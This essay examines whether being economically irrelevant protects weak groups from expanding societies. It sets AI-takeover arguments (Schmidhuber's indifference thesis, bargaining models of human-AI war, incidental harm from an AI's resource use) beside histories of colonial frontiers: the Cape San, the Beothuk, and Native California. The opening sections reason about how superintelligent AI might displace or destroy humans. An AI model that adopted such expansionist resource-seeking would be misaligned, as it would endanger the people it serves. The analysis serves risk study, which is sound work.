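# Does economic irrelevance protect weak groups from more powerful, expanding societies?

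## The claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold

A group is economically irrelevant to a more powerful society when its labour, goods and purchases are worth little or nothing to that society. Its land may still be worth a great deal. Hunters who live beside a cattle-ranching colony can be in this position, and so can tenants whose landlord would earn more from sheep than from their rents. Many people assume that such groups are fairly safe because powerful societies leave alone those who have nothing they want.

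The assumption now matters in discussions of artificial intelligence. If AI systems come to do every kind of work better and more cheaply than people, they may have no use for human labour. Some writers find this reassuring because they think machines that need nothing from people would leave people alone. Nobody can observe that future yet, but history contains many encounters between a group with little to sell and an expanding society, meaning one whose population, herds, industry or machines keep needing more land, water, energy or materials.

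Most of the historical evidence here concerns three groups of people. The first is foragers, who live mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering, and who met European stock farmers on colonial frontiers such as the Cape of Good Hope. *A total extinction confidently hoped for* (Adhikari, 2010) recounts how colonists there destroyed San society almost completely. The second is uncontacted peoples, who avoid lasting contact with outsiders, usually by choice, and some of whom still live that way. The third is English commoners, who grazed animals and gathered fuel on land that others owned, and tenants in the Scottish Highlands. Their own countrymen took away their access to land.

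### The case for indifference

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has argued since at least 2017 that superintelligent machines will mostly ignore people. His laboratories developed long short-term memory, a type of neural network that greatly improved speech recognition and machine translation in the 2010s. When the consulting firm BCG asked him whether superintelligence might be dangerous, he answered that most beings are "mostly interested in those who are similar to themselves". He argued that similar beings share goals and can therefore help or hinder each other, which is why politicians pay attention to other politicians and frogs to other frogs. He expected superintelligent AIs to pay attention to each other for the same reason. He added that people do not kill ants just because ants are less intelligent, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all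 the humans.

In an interview for The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber turned this into a rule about fear. He said the one to fear is someone who shares your goals and has to fight you for them, so a man's worst enemy is another man. But two parties with quite different goals can still need the same resource. A herder raising cattle and a hunter seeking antelope both need the water hole, even though neither has any interest in the other's project.

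Schmidhuber answers that AIs will find their resources elsewhere. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he wrote that space is hostile to humans but friendly to well-designed robots, and that it holds far more resources than the biosphere, a "thin film" that catches less than a billionth of the sunlight. He expects self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt and beyond. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reported a keynote speech in which he predicted that the expansion will begin this century and cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) again told an audience that AIs that set their own goals will go where most of the matter and energy is. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, adds that fighting humans would be risky, and asks why a superintelligence would take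 on "8+ billion territorial primates" for a single planet when there is so much unoccupied space around it. Kornetzke shares the general worry about superintelligence, and objects only when people treat possible extermination as an obvious consequence of superior intelligence.

The argument from space is about how valuable the Earth is compared with other places, so it would be equally strong or weak whatever human labour was worth. It also depends on timing, because the Earth's resources are the closest ones for machines built there.

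Some of Schmidhuber's other remarks fit badly with the comfort he draws from irrelevance. He conceded to The Hindu that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they did not know existed. According to the episode description of *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he also argues that AI scientists will be fascinated by their own origins and so have a motive to protect life. That argument depends on life being interesting to AIs, which is close to the opposite of being irrelevant. The motive may also be temporary, since he wrote in Scientific American that some AIs will stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it".

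Schmidhuber was more pessimistic in an older email interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. He wrote that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed" because many users will give their AIs goals that partly conflict with those of other humans or of humanity at large. He added that physics and the availability of resources will then determine which goals help their AIs multiply. If so, the dominant AIs will be good at getting resources, and it is hard to see why all of them would ignore nearby resources. Even if most AIs leave, human safety depends on what the rest do.

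A broader argument for indifference draws on biology and game theory. Agents that seek power and have clashing goals seldom fight to the end. They usually cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Swimmers steer around jellyfish, humans have no dealings with most marine species, and rival firms usually find it cheaper to enter a new market than to try to destroy each other. Greater capability need not change this pattern, because it makes rivals easier to avoid as well as easier to destroy. We therefore can't infer that a powerful group would destroy a weaker one just because it could. But the peaceful relationships cited largely involve species whose habitat nobody wanted, so they tell us little about species whose habitat people do want. Human indifference did not protect the animals of cleared rainforests.

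### What the cost of conflict does and does not buy

Political scientists have a more precise version of the idea that fighting is wasteful. According to Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War*, as long as war is costly, there is a range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, regardless of each side's chance of winning or the exact costs.

Suppose two parties dispute a territory worth 1. The stronger would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cause losses worth *a* to the stronger and *b* to the weaker. The stronger therefore expects *p* − *a* from war, and the weaker expects 1 − *p* − *b*. Any division that gives the stronger a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* leaves both better off than war would. Such a division always exists because the losses are above zero.

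The losses that war inflicts on both sides are probably the best reason to expect restraint from a powerful party, even when the contest is very unequal. But the peace may still leave the weaker side with almost nothing. If the stronger side has a 0.99 probability of winning and expects losses worth 0.01 of what is in dispute, it will accept no share below 0.98, and the weaker side can keep at most 0.02. In general, the weaker side's best share is (1 − *p*) + *a*, its chance of winning plus the losses it can inflict. In the model, a people that flees at the sight of armed riders has reached an efficient settlement, because both sides avoid the losses of fighting. Both sides therefore have a reason to avoid war, but the stronger side has very little reason to leave the weaker one where it is.

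Even avoiding war is not certain. Goldstein (2025) applies the same model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* and argues that two standard causes of war are especially likely between humans and machines. One is bad information, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. The other is that each side finds it hard to make promises the other can believe. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (November 2026) draws on the theory of conflict to argue that a party gaining power cannot make a believable promise to honour the present bargain later, when it could impose one better for itself, and that the weakening party therefore has a reason to act early.

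Goldstein writes about AI with broadly human abilities, where a fight might be close. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* raises a worry that seems more relevant to machines far beyond that level, which is that a conflict that brings heavy losses for humans might not do so for the AIs. In the algebra above, *a* would then be close to zero, and so would the share the weaker side could hope to keep.

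### Four ways of mattering to a stronger party

People who call a group irrelevant usually mean that nobody wants to hire its members or sell them anything. The Khoikhoi, a herding people at the Cape, were relevant in this sense. They knew the country and were skilled with animals, and the trekboers, the migrant Dutch-speaking stock farmers of the interior, valued them as herdsmen, guides and trackers. But settlers thought the labour of foragers unsuited to their needs and, Adhikari writes, often regarded foragers themselves as expendable.

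Some people hope that humans will always be useful partners to AI, as the Khoikhoi were to the farmers. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote that where machines complement humans, "people remain indispensable for value creation and retain bargaining power". The claim that irrelevance protects weak groups is a separate hope, which people could fall back on if humans stopped being useful to AI.

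A group can also matter because of where it is. The San had no goods that the trekboers needed, but they lived among the springs and pastures that the trekboers' herds depended on. In that dry country, whoever held the permanent water controlled the grazing for a long way around it.

An economically irrelevant group can still matter to a stronger one if it is dangerous. San bands were mobile, hardy and scattered over rough ground, which made them much harder to subdue than the Khoikhoi. The ability to resist makes a group's land harder to take, but it also gives the stronger party a reason to get rid of people it would otherwise have ignored. Humans who can switch off an AI, or build a rival to it, would be in the same position, however little their work was worth.

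Finally, a group may have standing, meaning that the law protects it or the stronger party has scruples about harming it. Foragers on the colonial frontier had little of either. Colonial land law recognised fixed boundaries, title deeds and exclusive use, which were not part of the foragers' way of life, and settlers justified dispossession by saying that foragers merely inhabited the land, as animals do. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subservient because humans will set its goals. Such an AI would give people a kind of standing even if it didn't need their labour.

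Schmidhuber's ants seem safe to ignore because, in most places and at most times, they don't matter in any of these ways. Someone who says "they will have no use for us" has ruled out only that we would matter as workers or customers.

### The displacement condition

A rule of thumb helps to keep these considerations apart. It comes from no historian or economist, and its only purpose is to make very different cases comparable. Call it the displacement condition. A stronger party takes land when

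L > C + W + N

L is how much more the land is worth to the newcomer than the next best place it could use. C is the cost of taking the land, in armed men, lost livestock and delay. W is the value to the newcomer of having the present holders stay where they are, for instance as suppliers, rent-payers or customers. N is the legal or moral penalty the newcomer expects to face, which may be much smaller than the one set by law.

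Economic irrelevance sets W to zero. This helps the weaker group in one way, since nobody enslaves or taxes people from whom there is nothing to gain. But W is on the same side of the inequality as the things that hold the newcomer back, so setting it to zero also removes a reason to spare the group. If the holders raid cattle or threaten to, W falls below zero, because their presence is then a loss to the newcomer.

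A second problem with W is that it includes only what the newcomer would lose by displacing people. A farmer who can take the pasture and then employ its former owners on it loses nothing, so their usefulness does not protect their land.

At the Cape, a San band usually had between ten and thirty members, and in the dry interior it might use a territory of as much as 400 square kilometres. From 1714 the Cape government leased out grazing land as "loan farms" of 6,000 acres, or about 24 square kilometres, so a territory that size could hold about 16 of them. A government or a farmer would have weighed those 16 cattle farms against a few families whose labour the settlers did not want.

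The following table uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. It compares three territories of the same size, held by bands that are equally irrelevant economically.

| Invented case | L | C | W | N | C + W + N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good grazing, no enforceable title | 100 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 25 | Farmers take the land |
| Near-desert, no enforceable title | 15 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 25 | The band keeps the land |
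| Good grazing, title that courts enforce | 100 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 140 | The band keeps the land |

W is zero in every row, so irrelevance cannot explain why the results differ. Poor land protects the band in the near-desert, and the courts protect the band in the last row. Suppose the band in the first row traded something the farmers badly wanted and could get only while the band stayed put, so that W rose to 80. The right-hand side would then come to 105, and the farmers would do better to leave the band alone because it was useful to them.

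The near-desert case is also less secure than it looks. If better guns and wells cut C from 20 to 5, the right-hand side drops to 10, and land worth 15 is worth taking, even though the people there have done nothing and are as irrelevant as before. An expanding society tends to push L up and C down over time, so a group that passes the test in one generation may fail it in the next. The reassuring claim therefore holds only if something other than irrelevance keeps the land unattractive, the taking expensive or the penalty high, and continues to do so as the stronger society grows.

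The rule is crude because it assumes that somebody weighs gains against losses, and it has no term for hatred or revenge. It also treats "the newcomer" as one party, whereas the Cape frontier had many farmers, each with his own L and C, under a colonial state too weak to control them. Officials may want to limit violence, but that adds little to N if nobody within several days' ride can enforce restraint.

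### Harm without a decision

A more serious limit is that the displacement condition describes a choice, and a group can be harmed without anyone having made a choice about it. Deliberate targeting is harm that someone intends, such as killing, expulsion or the taking of children. Taking land from people known to be living on it also counts as deliberate targeting, even when the taker bears them no ill will. Incidental harm follows from the pursuit of something else. When a farmer's cattle eat the grass and drink the spring dry, the game goes elsewhere and the hunters go hungry. Their hunger is incidental even if the farmer foresees it, as long as it is not part of what he is trying to do.

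Incidental harm can occur without any comparison of L with C + W + N. In Schmidhuber's own example, humans exterminated species they didn't know existed. So an actor that is truly indifferent, and would never go to the trouble of driving anyone out, can still make a place unlivable. The same holds for the bargaining argument. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* treats AI as affecting humans through what it produces and the resources it consumes, even if the two never negotiate.

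### The bias in the cases

The historical cases are not a fair sample of encounters between strong and weak groups. Historians study the Cape San partly because the colony destroyed them and the destruction left written records. Groups that a stronger neighbour left alone appear in few archives. The San had shared southern Africa with Khoikhoi herders and Bantu-speaking farmers for roughly 1,600 years before the Dutch arrived in 1652. Those neighbours generally pushed the San onto drier, more rugged land. Adhikari describes armed conflict, but also intermarriage, peaceful co-existence, and San healers and rain-makers who served the farming communities. Historians know far less about those 1,600 years than about the eighteenth century.

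The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because bands that starved or scattered before anyone literate came near them left no record. The cases can therefore show how unwanted peoples lost their land or their lives, and what stopped that process where something did, but not what share of unwanted peoples suffered these losses.

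## How expansion harms people it does not target

Foragers on a pastoral frontier could be starving before any settler had decided to harm them. *'We are Determined to Exterminate Them'* (Adhikari, 2014) compares frontiers in southern Africa, Australia and the Americas where commercial stock farmers moved onto foragers' land and raised sheep or cattle over large areas for distant markets. Much the same chain of events led to hunger on each frontier.

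The harm began when settlers' herds, often larger than the land could support, ate down the grazing, drained the pools and fouled what water was left. They also trampled edible plants. Wild grazing animals moved away, and settlers shot many of the rest: antelope in Africa, bison in North America, kangaroos in Australia, and in South America the guanaco, a wild relative of the llama.

Foragers normally cope with a local shortage by moving elsewhere, and many followed a yearly round that took them to different foods in different seasons. Stock farmers broke up that round by taking the best land first, along with its springs and river banks. A territory can support only as many people as it feeds in its worst season. If a band spends the driest months at one spring, a farm beside that spring can make the whole territory unlivable, even though the farm covers a small part of it. *An antipodean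 genocide* (Moses, 2000) describes an early case on the Hawkesbury River near Sydney, where 400 British settlers held both banks in the 1790s and blocked Aboriginal people's access to water and food.

Settlers who knew whom they were shutting out did harm deliberately, but herds also did damage far beyond the land that settlers claimed. Many farmers used a registered farm only as a base and grazed their animals across open country, so a band could lose its food to the cattle of a farmer it had never met. Hungry bands often had little choice but to kill livestock, which brought reprisals.

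### Why foragers had so little time

Many foragers stored little food because they moved with the seasons and couldn't carry much, and because they could ordinarily count on finding more. So they suffered quickly when the supply fell.

A band that stores no food can go hungry as soon as an expanding society's herds and hunters reduce what it can find. Suppose a band of 25 people needs 50,000 calories a day and usually finds 60,000. If the herds and hunters cut that by a third, to 40,000, the band is short by a fifth of what it needs from the first day. A farming village of the same size with the same daily shortfall, but with six months' grain in store, could make up the difference for 900 days. In that time the villagers could plant more, send people away to work or ask for help.

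Some foragers stored food. Native Californians stored acorns, and the Beothuk of Newfoundland built storehouses. Stored food can delay hunger, but not for long if people have lost the place where they got it.

How much time foragers had depended on how fast the frontier moved. Herders who kept animals mainly for their own use entered foragers' territory gradually. Adhikari writes that there was bloodshed and displacement, but that some foragers joined the herding society, became its clients or lived alongside it to mutual benefit. Colonists who grew crops occupied land more completely than either subsistence or commercial herders, but they tended to advance field by field. Commercial stock farmers moved much faster because they had buyers for as many animals as they could raise, and cattle could walk to market from places too remote for grain to be worth hauling. They moved faster still during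 droughts, when they went looking for new pasture.

The historian Raymond Evans estimates that Queensland's pastoral frontier advanced by as much as 300 kilometres a year at the height of the land rush in the early 1860s. At that speed, a frontier would take 24 days to cross a square territory 20 kilometres wide, which has the same area as the largest San territories at the Cape (400 square kilometres). Tasmanian graziers began to arrive in what became Victoria in about 1834, and Aboriginal societies there were destroyed within 15 years.

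A policy can push a frontier onto people's land even if nobody who made it had them in mind. In 1822 Britain cut its duty on Australian wool to one-sixth of the duty on German wool. Until then, according to Moses, the colonial government had wanted small, densely settled farms on the English pattern and had encouraged Aboriginal people to take part. Wool made huge sheep runs more profitable. Crook and Short write in *A political economy of genocide in Australia* that by the 1860s, 4,000 Europeans with 20 million sheep had occupied the grazing lands of the south-east. The size of the flocks, 5,000 sheep for each European, helps explain how so few settlers could displace so many Aboriginal people.

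Gold mining had a similar effect. Stock farming grew to feed the miners in California and Queensland, spread far beyond the goldfields, and often continued after the gold ran out.

### Disease after first contact

Newcomers also brought infections, usually without meaning to. Measles is an example of why isolated peoples were so vulnerable. In 1957 the statistician Maurice Bartlett studied records from 19 English and Welsh towns and found that measles was constantly present only in cities of more than about 250,000 people. In a small population the virus infects nearly everyone within reach and then dies out. It may not return for decades, and by then most of the immune people have died of other causes. The next outbreak is therefore almost as bad as the first. Because adults fall ill along with children, there may be nobody well enough to hunt, fetch water or feed the infants.

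Disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon, according to *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a report by Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous rights. For this figure, the report's chapter on contact cites a peer-reviewed study of censuses, *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014). The study examined the records of 238 surviving Indigenous societies in Brazil. Among the records that captured a fall around the time of contact, three in four showed a loss of more than 80 per cent.

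The 80 per cent is therefore a well-founded measure of how many people disappeared, but the censuses can't show that disease killed them all. The missing may have died of measles, hunger or gunshot wounds, or joined another people. Hamilton and colleagues dated contact from the start of lasting peaceful relations with outsiders. For 22 peoples they also had an earlier estimate, made on average 45 years before contact, when the populations were on average 5.5 times as large. That corresponds to a fall of about 82 per cent before peaceful contact began, to which violence and flight could have contributed as well as infections passed on by neighbours. A partly different group of 24 peoples lost 43 per cent on average after contact.

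The study may also understate the worst outcomes, since it includes only peoples who survived, and about three quarters of Brazil's known Indigenous societies did not.

A single epidemic usually killed less than 80 per cent of a people. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 recorded epidemics among 59 peoples between 1875 and 2008. On average, an epidemic killed 25 per cent of the population within a year, but the toll ranged from less than 1 per cent to 97 per cent. At the average rate, and with no births in between, it would take six epidemics to kill more than 80 per cent of a people. Epidemics in the same society came about seven years apart on average, and closer together soon after contact. So disease alone could cause a loss that large, but it would normally take repeated outbreaks,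 one exceptionally deadly outbreak, or hunger and violence as well.

Researchers disagree about why Indigenous populations collapsed. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes two explanations. The more widely accepted one is that Indigenous Americans were innately susceptible to diseases that Europeans had lived with for centuries. The other treats disease as one cause among several and gives much more weight to war, killing, poor sanitation and falling birth rates. The two are compatible, because even a person with no immunity is more likely to survive if somebody brings food and water.

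The best evidence on food and nursing comes from a few small groups. The anthropologist Kim Hill reached some newly contacted peoples within weeks of contact, and he and his co-authors report that deaths fell almost to zero when carers fed the sick and treated them around the clock. In a band of 25 Northern Ache contacted in Paraguay in 1978, one person died as a result of contact. In another Ache group of 35, where a missionary family stayed permanently, nobody did. Among the Yora of Peru, missionaries gave good care for up to six months and then went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks. The Yora had presumably not become more susceptible, so the loss of care is the most likely reason.

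Survival International is much less hopeful about medicine. It cites Sydney Possuelo, a Brazilian official who organised contact with the Arara people in 1981 and brought doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter. Many Arara died anyway. Hill's two successes involved a total of 60 people, with carers who stayed, so they show what good care can achieve under favourable conditions rather than what an invading society will usually provide.

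Eviction makes these deaths more likely because it takes away food and shelter when people are too ill to find more. Alex Tinyú, a Nukak man from Colombia, told Survival International that after influenza wiped out whole families, some of the surviving children starved because they had no parents or grandparents left. The Suruí Paiter of Brazil had their first official contact in 1969, but measles and tuberculosis killed three quarters of them between 1980 and 1986, as settlers and road builders poured onto their land. The settlers both took land and brought more infection, so we can't tell how many of the Suruí would have lived if they had kept their territory.

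Survivors may also lose their land before their numbers recover. Hamilton and colleagues found that most surviving peoples were growing again within a decade of contact, at around 4 per cent a year, though some of that growth came from immigration and the merging of groups. Even at that rate, a people reduced to a fifth of its former size would need about 41 years to recover. An expanding society is unlikely to leave land that looks empty alone for that long. Writing about the Yanomami in 1979, the anthropologist Alcida Ramos called epidemics "efficient instruments for creating empty lands for white occupation".

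### The Beothuk of Newfoundland

The Beothuk are probably the closest historical case to a people being destroyed without a plan. They hunted caribou in Newfoundland's interior in winter and caught fish and sea mammals on the coast in the warmer months. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Beothuk extinction* puts their number at probably fewer than 2,000 when Europeans first met them.

At first, Europeans came to Newfoundland only for the fishing season. According to Hakai Magazine, they switched in earnest to permanent camps about 150 years after they began coming, which effectively cut the Beothuk off from the coast. The fishermen wanted the same harbours and beaches as the Beothuk, and by occupying them they took away the coastal half of the Beothuk's yearly cycle without needing to pursue them inland.

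The Beothuk tried hard to adapt. They built large villages in the interior, long fences to steer caribou towards hunters, and storehouses. But the interior couldn't replace what they had lost. In *The Passing of the “Red Indians of Newfoundland”*, Maron describes how they withdrew inland and returned to the coast mainly to steal European goods, and how settlers retaliated for the thefts.

Tuberculosis was probably the worst of the diseases that reached the Beothuk. Underfed people are more likely to fall ill once infected, and sick people are less able to find food. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Disappearance of the Beothuk* estimates that there were about 350 Beothuk in 1768 and 72 in 1811. By the 1820s some colonists feared that the Beothuk would soon be extinct and wanted to make contact. William Cormack walked across the interior for 30 days in 1822 without meeting any. In 1827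 he founded the Boeothick Institution, whose expeditions also found nobody. Shawnadithit, often called the last of her people, died of tuberculosis on 6 June 1829.

The Beothuk supplied little that the newcomers wanted, but this did not protect them. Pastore argues in *Fishermen, Furriers, and Beothuks* that Newfoundland's economy in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries hindered meaningful dealings between the Beothuk and Europeans. He contrasts their fate with that of the neighbouring Micmac and Montagnais, who adapted to the European presence and survived.

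Historians disagree about how much each cause contributed to the Beothuk's decline. The archaeologist Donald Holly told Hakai Magazine that fighting was at times intense but that "what really did them in was taking their livelihood". The Dictionary of Canadian Biography blames disease and settler violence. Nobody documented disease among the Beothuk during the early period of contact, so its effect before the eighteenth century is largely guesswork. Some survivors seem to have joined neighbouring peoples, so some Beothuk may have left descendants.

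They also disagree about intent. Adhikari, in *Now We Are Natives*, calls the destruction of the Beothuk genocidal and attributes it mainly to British settlers. The blog post *Shawandithit* (2016) says there was no genocide and wrongly claims that all historians agree. It quotes the entry in Samuel Totten and Paul Bartrop's *Dictionary of Genocide*, which finds that "the critical component of intent is absent" because the British government had no policy of destroying the Beothuk. Part of the disagreement is about whose intentions count, since settlers can kill people under a government that has no policy of killing them.

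From what is known, the Beothuk are a better example of incidental harm than most cases, but an imperfect one. Some settlers killed Beothuk people, and others knowingly occupied shores the Beothuk used.

### Counting the causes in California

Figures from California allow a rough attempt to separate the causes. The state's Native population fell by about 120,000, or 80 per cent, from about 150,000 in 1846, when the United States began its conquest, to about 30,000 in 1870. Historians' estimates of the number killed by settlers, militias and soldiers vary. Gary Anderson's is no more than 2,000, Sherburne Cook's is 4,300, and Benjamin Madley's, which runs to 1873, is between 9,492 and 16,094.

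| Estimate | Violent deaths | Share of the fall of 120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson, upper limit | 2,000 | 1.7% |
| Cook | 4,300 | 3.6% |
| Madley, low | 9,492 | 7.9% |
| Madley, high | 16,094 | 13.4% |

Even Madley's highest estimate of direct killings equals less than a seventh of the population decline. This comparison is rough, partly because many killings probably left no record. Population also depends on births, so the murder of a young woman reduces it by the children she would have had as well. But the true number of killings would have to be several times Madley's highest estimate to account for most of the decline.

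Deliberate acts also contributed to the remaining 87 per cent or more of the decline. Settlers took between 10,000 and 27,000 Native Californians as forced labourers, including 4,000 to 7,000 children. A state law of 1850 made much of this legal. Taking children left their communities with fewer people to have children later. Up to several thousand other people starved or died of overwork. If we suppose that 5,000 died this way, adding them to Madley's highest figure gives a total of about 21,000, which is still less than a fifth of the decline.

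The rest of the decline includes the effects of disease, hunger and low birth rates, which often resulted from people's choices. The government removed many Native people to reservations. An official who confines people where they can't hunt and then gives them too little to eat has harmed them deliberately, even if a doctor records the cause of death as pneumonia. Nobody has reliable figures for how many deaths from disease happened in such conditions. We can therefore tell from the numbers that direct killing was probably the smaller part of the decline, but not how much of the remainder was incidental.

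The Yuki of northern California suffered an even steeper loss, falling from perhaps 12,000 people when settlers invaded their land in the mid-1850s to no more than 300 by the mid-1860s. That loss of at least 11,700 people equals 73 per cent of Madley's highest estimate for violent deaths in the whole state. Unless most of the people killed in California were Yuki, hunger, disease and removal must also have caused many Yuki deaths.

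The destruction of the Yuki, however, was deliberate. In 1860 H. L. Hall went on a killing spree in the Eden Valley. He managed livestock for Judge Serranus Hastings, one of northern California's largest landholders. Adhikari reports that Hall boasted of provoking the conflict on purpose and recruited men prepared to kill every Yuki they came across.

The speed of a collapse doesn't show its cause either, because epidemics can reduce a population almost as fast as massacres. The Yuki figures imply a loss of about 31 per cent a year over ten years, while the Beothuk estimates for 1768 and 1811 imply about 3.6 per cent a year. That gap might suggest massacre in the first case and slow exclusion in the second. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* reports that the Nambikwara of Brazil lost 90 per cent of their people to epidemics between 1948 and 1956. That is about 25 per cent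 a year, close to the rate for the Yuki.

### Destruction without a single intent

The Australian historian Tony Barta proposed a way to describe destruction on this scale without having to show that anyone planned it. Most of the Aboriginal population loss during colonisation came from disease, starvation and falling birth rates, and governments at times tried to protect Aboriginal people. Barta argued that the loss was nonetheless a product of how colonial society worked. Settlers lived by occupying land that Aboriginal people needed to survive, and he called the resulting relationship between the two peoples "relations of genocide".

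Barta borrowed the form of his argument from Marx. For Marx, a factory owner exploits workers because of their respective positions, even if he is kind. Similarly, a settler could bear Aboriginal people no ill will and still run sheep on their hunting grounds. Barta called colonial Australia a genocidal society without a genocidal state, and saw Nazi Germany as the reverse.

Crook and Short accept that unfamiliar diseases such as smallpox killed the most people, but they trace the wider destruction to an economic system in which English textile mills needed wool and graziers needed land to supply it. They write that this destruction did not come from "a premeditated, state-led plan to kill a group".

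Barta conceded that genocide, strictly speaking, cannot be a crime of unintended consequences. His critics think he still lets the guilty off too easily. Moses (2002), in *Conceptual blockages and definitional dilemmas in the 'racial century'*, credits him with drawing attention to pressures that historians who look only at state policy tend to miss. But he objects that Barta defines away the problem of intention, which leaves mass death for which no one may be responsible, since only people who make choices can be guilty of crimes. In his earlier article on Australia, Moses had compared genocide to murder, not manslaughter. He accepted there that most Aboriginal deaths were unintended side effects of colonisation, and looked for genocide in the moments when resistance led settlers and governments to turn to extermination.

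The two positions can be reconciled. Barta explains how a society could destroy a people when many of its members, and perhaps most, had no wish to do so. Those who learned what was happening and carried on can still be held responsible, even if the harm was incidental to their aims.

The British Colonial Office repeatedly warned the governors and graziers of Australia not to exterminate Aboriginal people. In 1837 a parliamentary committee urged the government to take moral responsibility for the Indigenous peoples of its colonies before they ceased to exist, but very little changed. One official eventually wrote that he didn't suppose any method could be found to avert "the impending catastrophe". Moses points out that nineteenth-century English law presumed that people intended the foreseeable results of their actions, and by that standard he thinks the British government shared responsibility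 with the colonists who did the killing. The officials could have prevented many of the deaths, but doing so would have meant giving up control of the land.

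## How competition for land turned into deliberate killing

Settlers who at first paid foragers little attention often ended up trying to kill all of them. Adhikari finds much the same sequence on frontiers in southern Africa, Australia and North America. Stock farmers occupied the best land and water, and the foragers went hungry. The foragers then raided livestock, killed herders in the pastures and attacked farmsteads, usually at night. Farmers took revenge, often on people who had nothing to do with the raids. The violence grew until armed parties set out to clear whole districts, killing women and children as well as men.

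In this account, competition for land, water and game was the underlying cause of the killing, and resistance usually triggered it. Settlers turned to extermination when foragers fought back hard enough to threaten the settlers' lives, their income or the colony itself. A people could therefore become a target for resisting harm that nobody had aimed at it.

### Why reprisals grew into extermination

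Many neighbouring peoples have raided each other without either side trying to wipe out the other. Adhikari names six things that pushed conflicts between settlers and foragers towards extermination: the nature of commercial stock farming, access to world markets, racist ideas, superior weapons, the settlers' growing numbers, and the small scale of forager society.

Stock farmers lived far apart and were often in debt, so a single raid could ruin a family, and help was a long way off. They went armed, expected trouble and often attacked first. They also needed few workers, which gave them little reason to keep foragers alive. Demand from world markets sped up the destruction. In Tasmania and Victoria, which supplied wool to Britain, Aboriginal societies collapsed within about 15 years of the arrival of large-scale sheep farming. At the Cape, where farmers had fewer buyers, the destruction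 took much longer.

Guns and horses made killing fairly safe for the settlers, since even an old-fashioned musket had at least twice the range of a bow. Colonial governments, even weak ones, could supply ammunition and recognise settlers' land claims. Immigration kept adding to the settlers' numbers while disease reduced the foragers'. On some frontiers there were ten settler men for every settler woman, and the men's sexual violence spread venereal infections that left many Indigenous women unable to have children.

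A forager band seldom had more than eight or ten men of fighting age. If attackers killed five people in a band of 25, they had killed a fifth of the community. Recovery was slow because women rarely had more than four children. Bands also lacked permanent leaders who could make peace for neighbouring bands, so a settler who made peace with one band might still lose his cattle to another.

Racist ideas helped settlers justify killing people who had never raided anyone. Carl Lumholtz, a Norwegian ethnographer who travelled in Queensland in the 1880s, wrote about a farmer who shot every Aboriginal man he found on his land as a cattle killer, the women as mothers of cattle killers, and the children as future cattle killers. H. L. Hall made a similar argument about children in California.

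### A strict definition of genocide

Adhikari calls many of these campaigns genocide, using a definition that is in one way narrower than the legal one. The 1948 United Nations Genocide Convention covers several acts, including killing members of a group and forcibly transferring its children, when they are intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Adhikari requires the physical destruction of the whole group, or of so much of it that it can no longer reproduce itself biologically or culturally. He does not count forced assimilation without extensive bloodshed.

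Adhikari's test of intent is much easier to meet. *The Anatomy of a South African Genocide* (Adhikari 2010) argues that people show genocidal intent if they carry on with destructive acts, such as taking land, when they could reasonably be expected to foresee that the group will die out. The test requires no written order or overall plan, and the killers need not be acting for a state. A farmer who wanted only grazing land could meet it if he could see that the hunters were starving. We therefore can't infer from the term "genocide" alone that settlers set out to kill, and need evidence of what they did and said.

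### The Cape San

When the Dutch East India Company set up a station at Table Bay in 1652, about 30,000 San probably lived in what became the Cape Colony. Colonists first took land from Khoikhoi herders near the coast, and from about 1700 they clashed increasingly with the San. The Company drew stock farmers far into the interior by renting them loan farms on land that had belonged to other people.

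Adhikari estimates that no more than about 1,000 of the 15,000 free settlers in 1795 were independent livestock farmers. They controlled an enormous area because they held the permanent springs and could defend them with guns. Trekboer society depended on a steady supply of new land because the farmers' sons needed their own farms and overgrazing wore out the older pastures.

The San could retreat into drier country, which often belonged to another band, or they could fight. One morning a farmer found 40 oxen, 200 sheep, his dogs and horses, and some of his Khoikhoi herders dead. In 1792 raiders took 6,000 sheep and 253 cattle from the brothers who supplied most of the Company's meat. Raiders who couldn't escape with the animals often killed or maimed them.

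San fighters sometimes explained what they wanted. In 1738 a group of raiders told a Khoikhoi messenger that they were stealing stock to drive the farmers out of their land. In 1777 Koerikei, a San leader who had once lived among the colonists, shouted from a cliff to the commander of a party that had failed to catch him: "What are you doing in my territory?" He complained that the farmers had occupied all the places where eland and other game lived.

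The farmers fought mainly through the commando, a mounted militia that they led themselves. The Company supplied powder and shot, and in 1739 it made service compulsory for frontier farmers, though they could send a servant instead. The Company had never made a profit at the Cape, and commandos were a cheap way to defend the frontier. Khoikhoi servants, who often died in San raids while guarding the herds, made up a majority of some commandos.

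A commando usually found a camp by the light of its fires, surrounded it in the dark and attacked at dawn. In 1775 Adriaan van Jaarsveld's men shot several hippopotamuses and left the meat for the San. When people gathered to eat it, the commando crept back and killed 122 of them.

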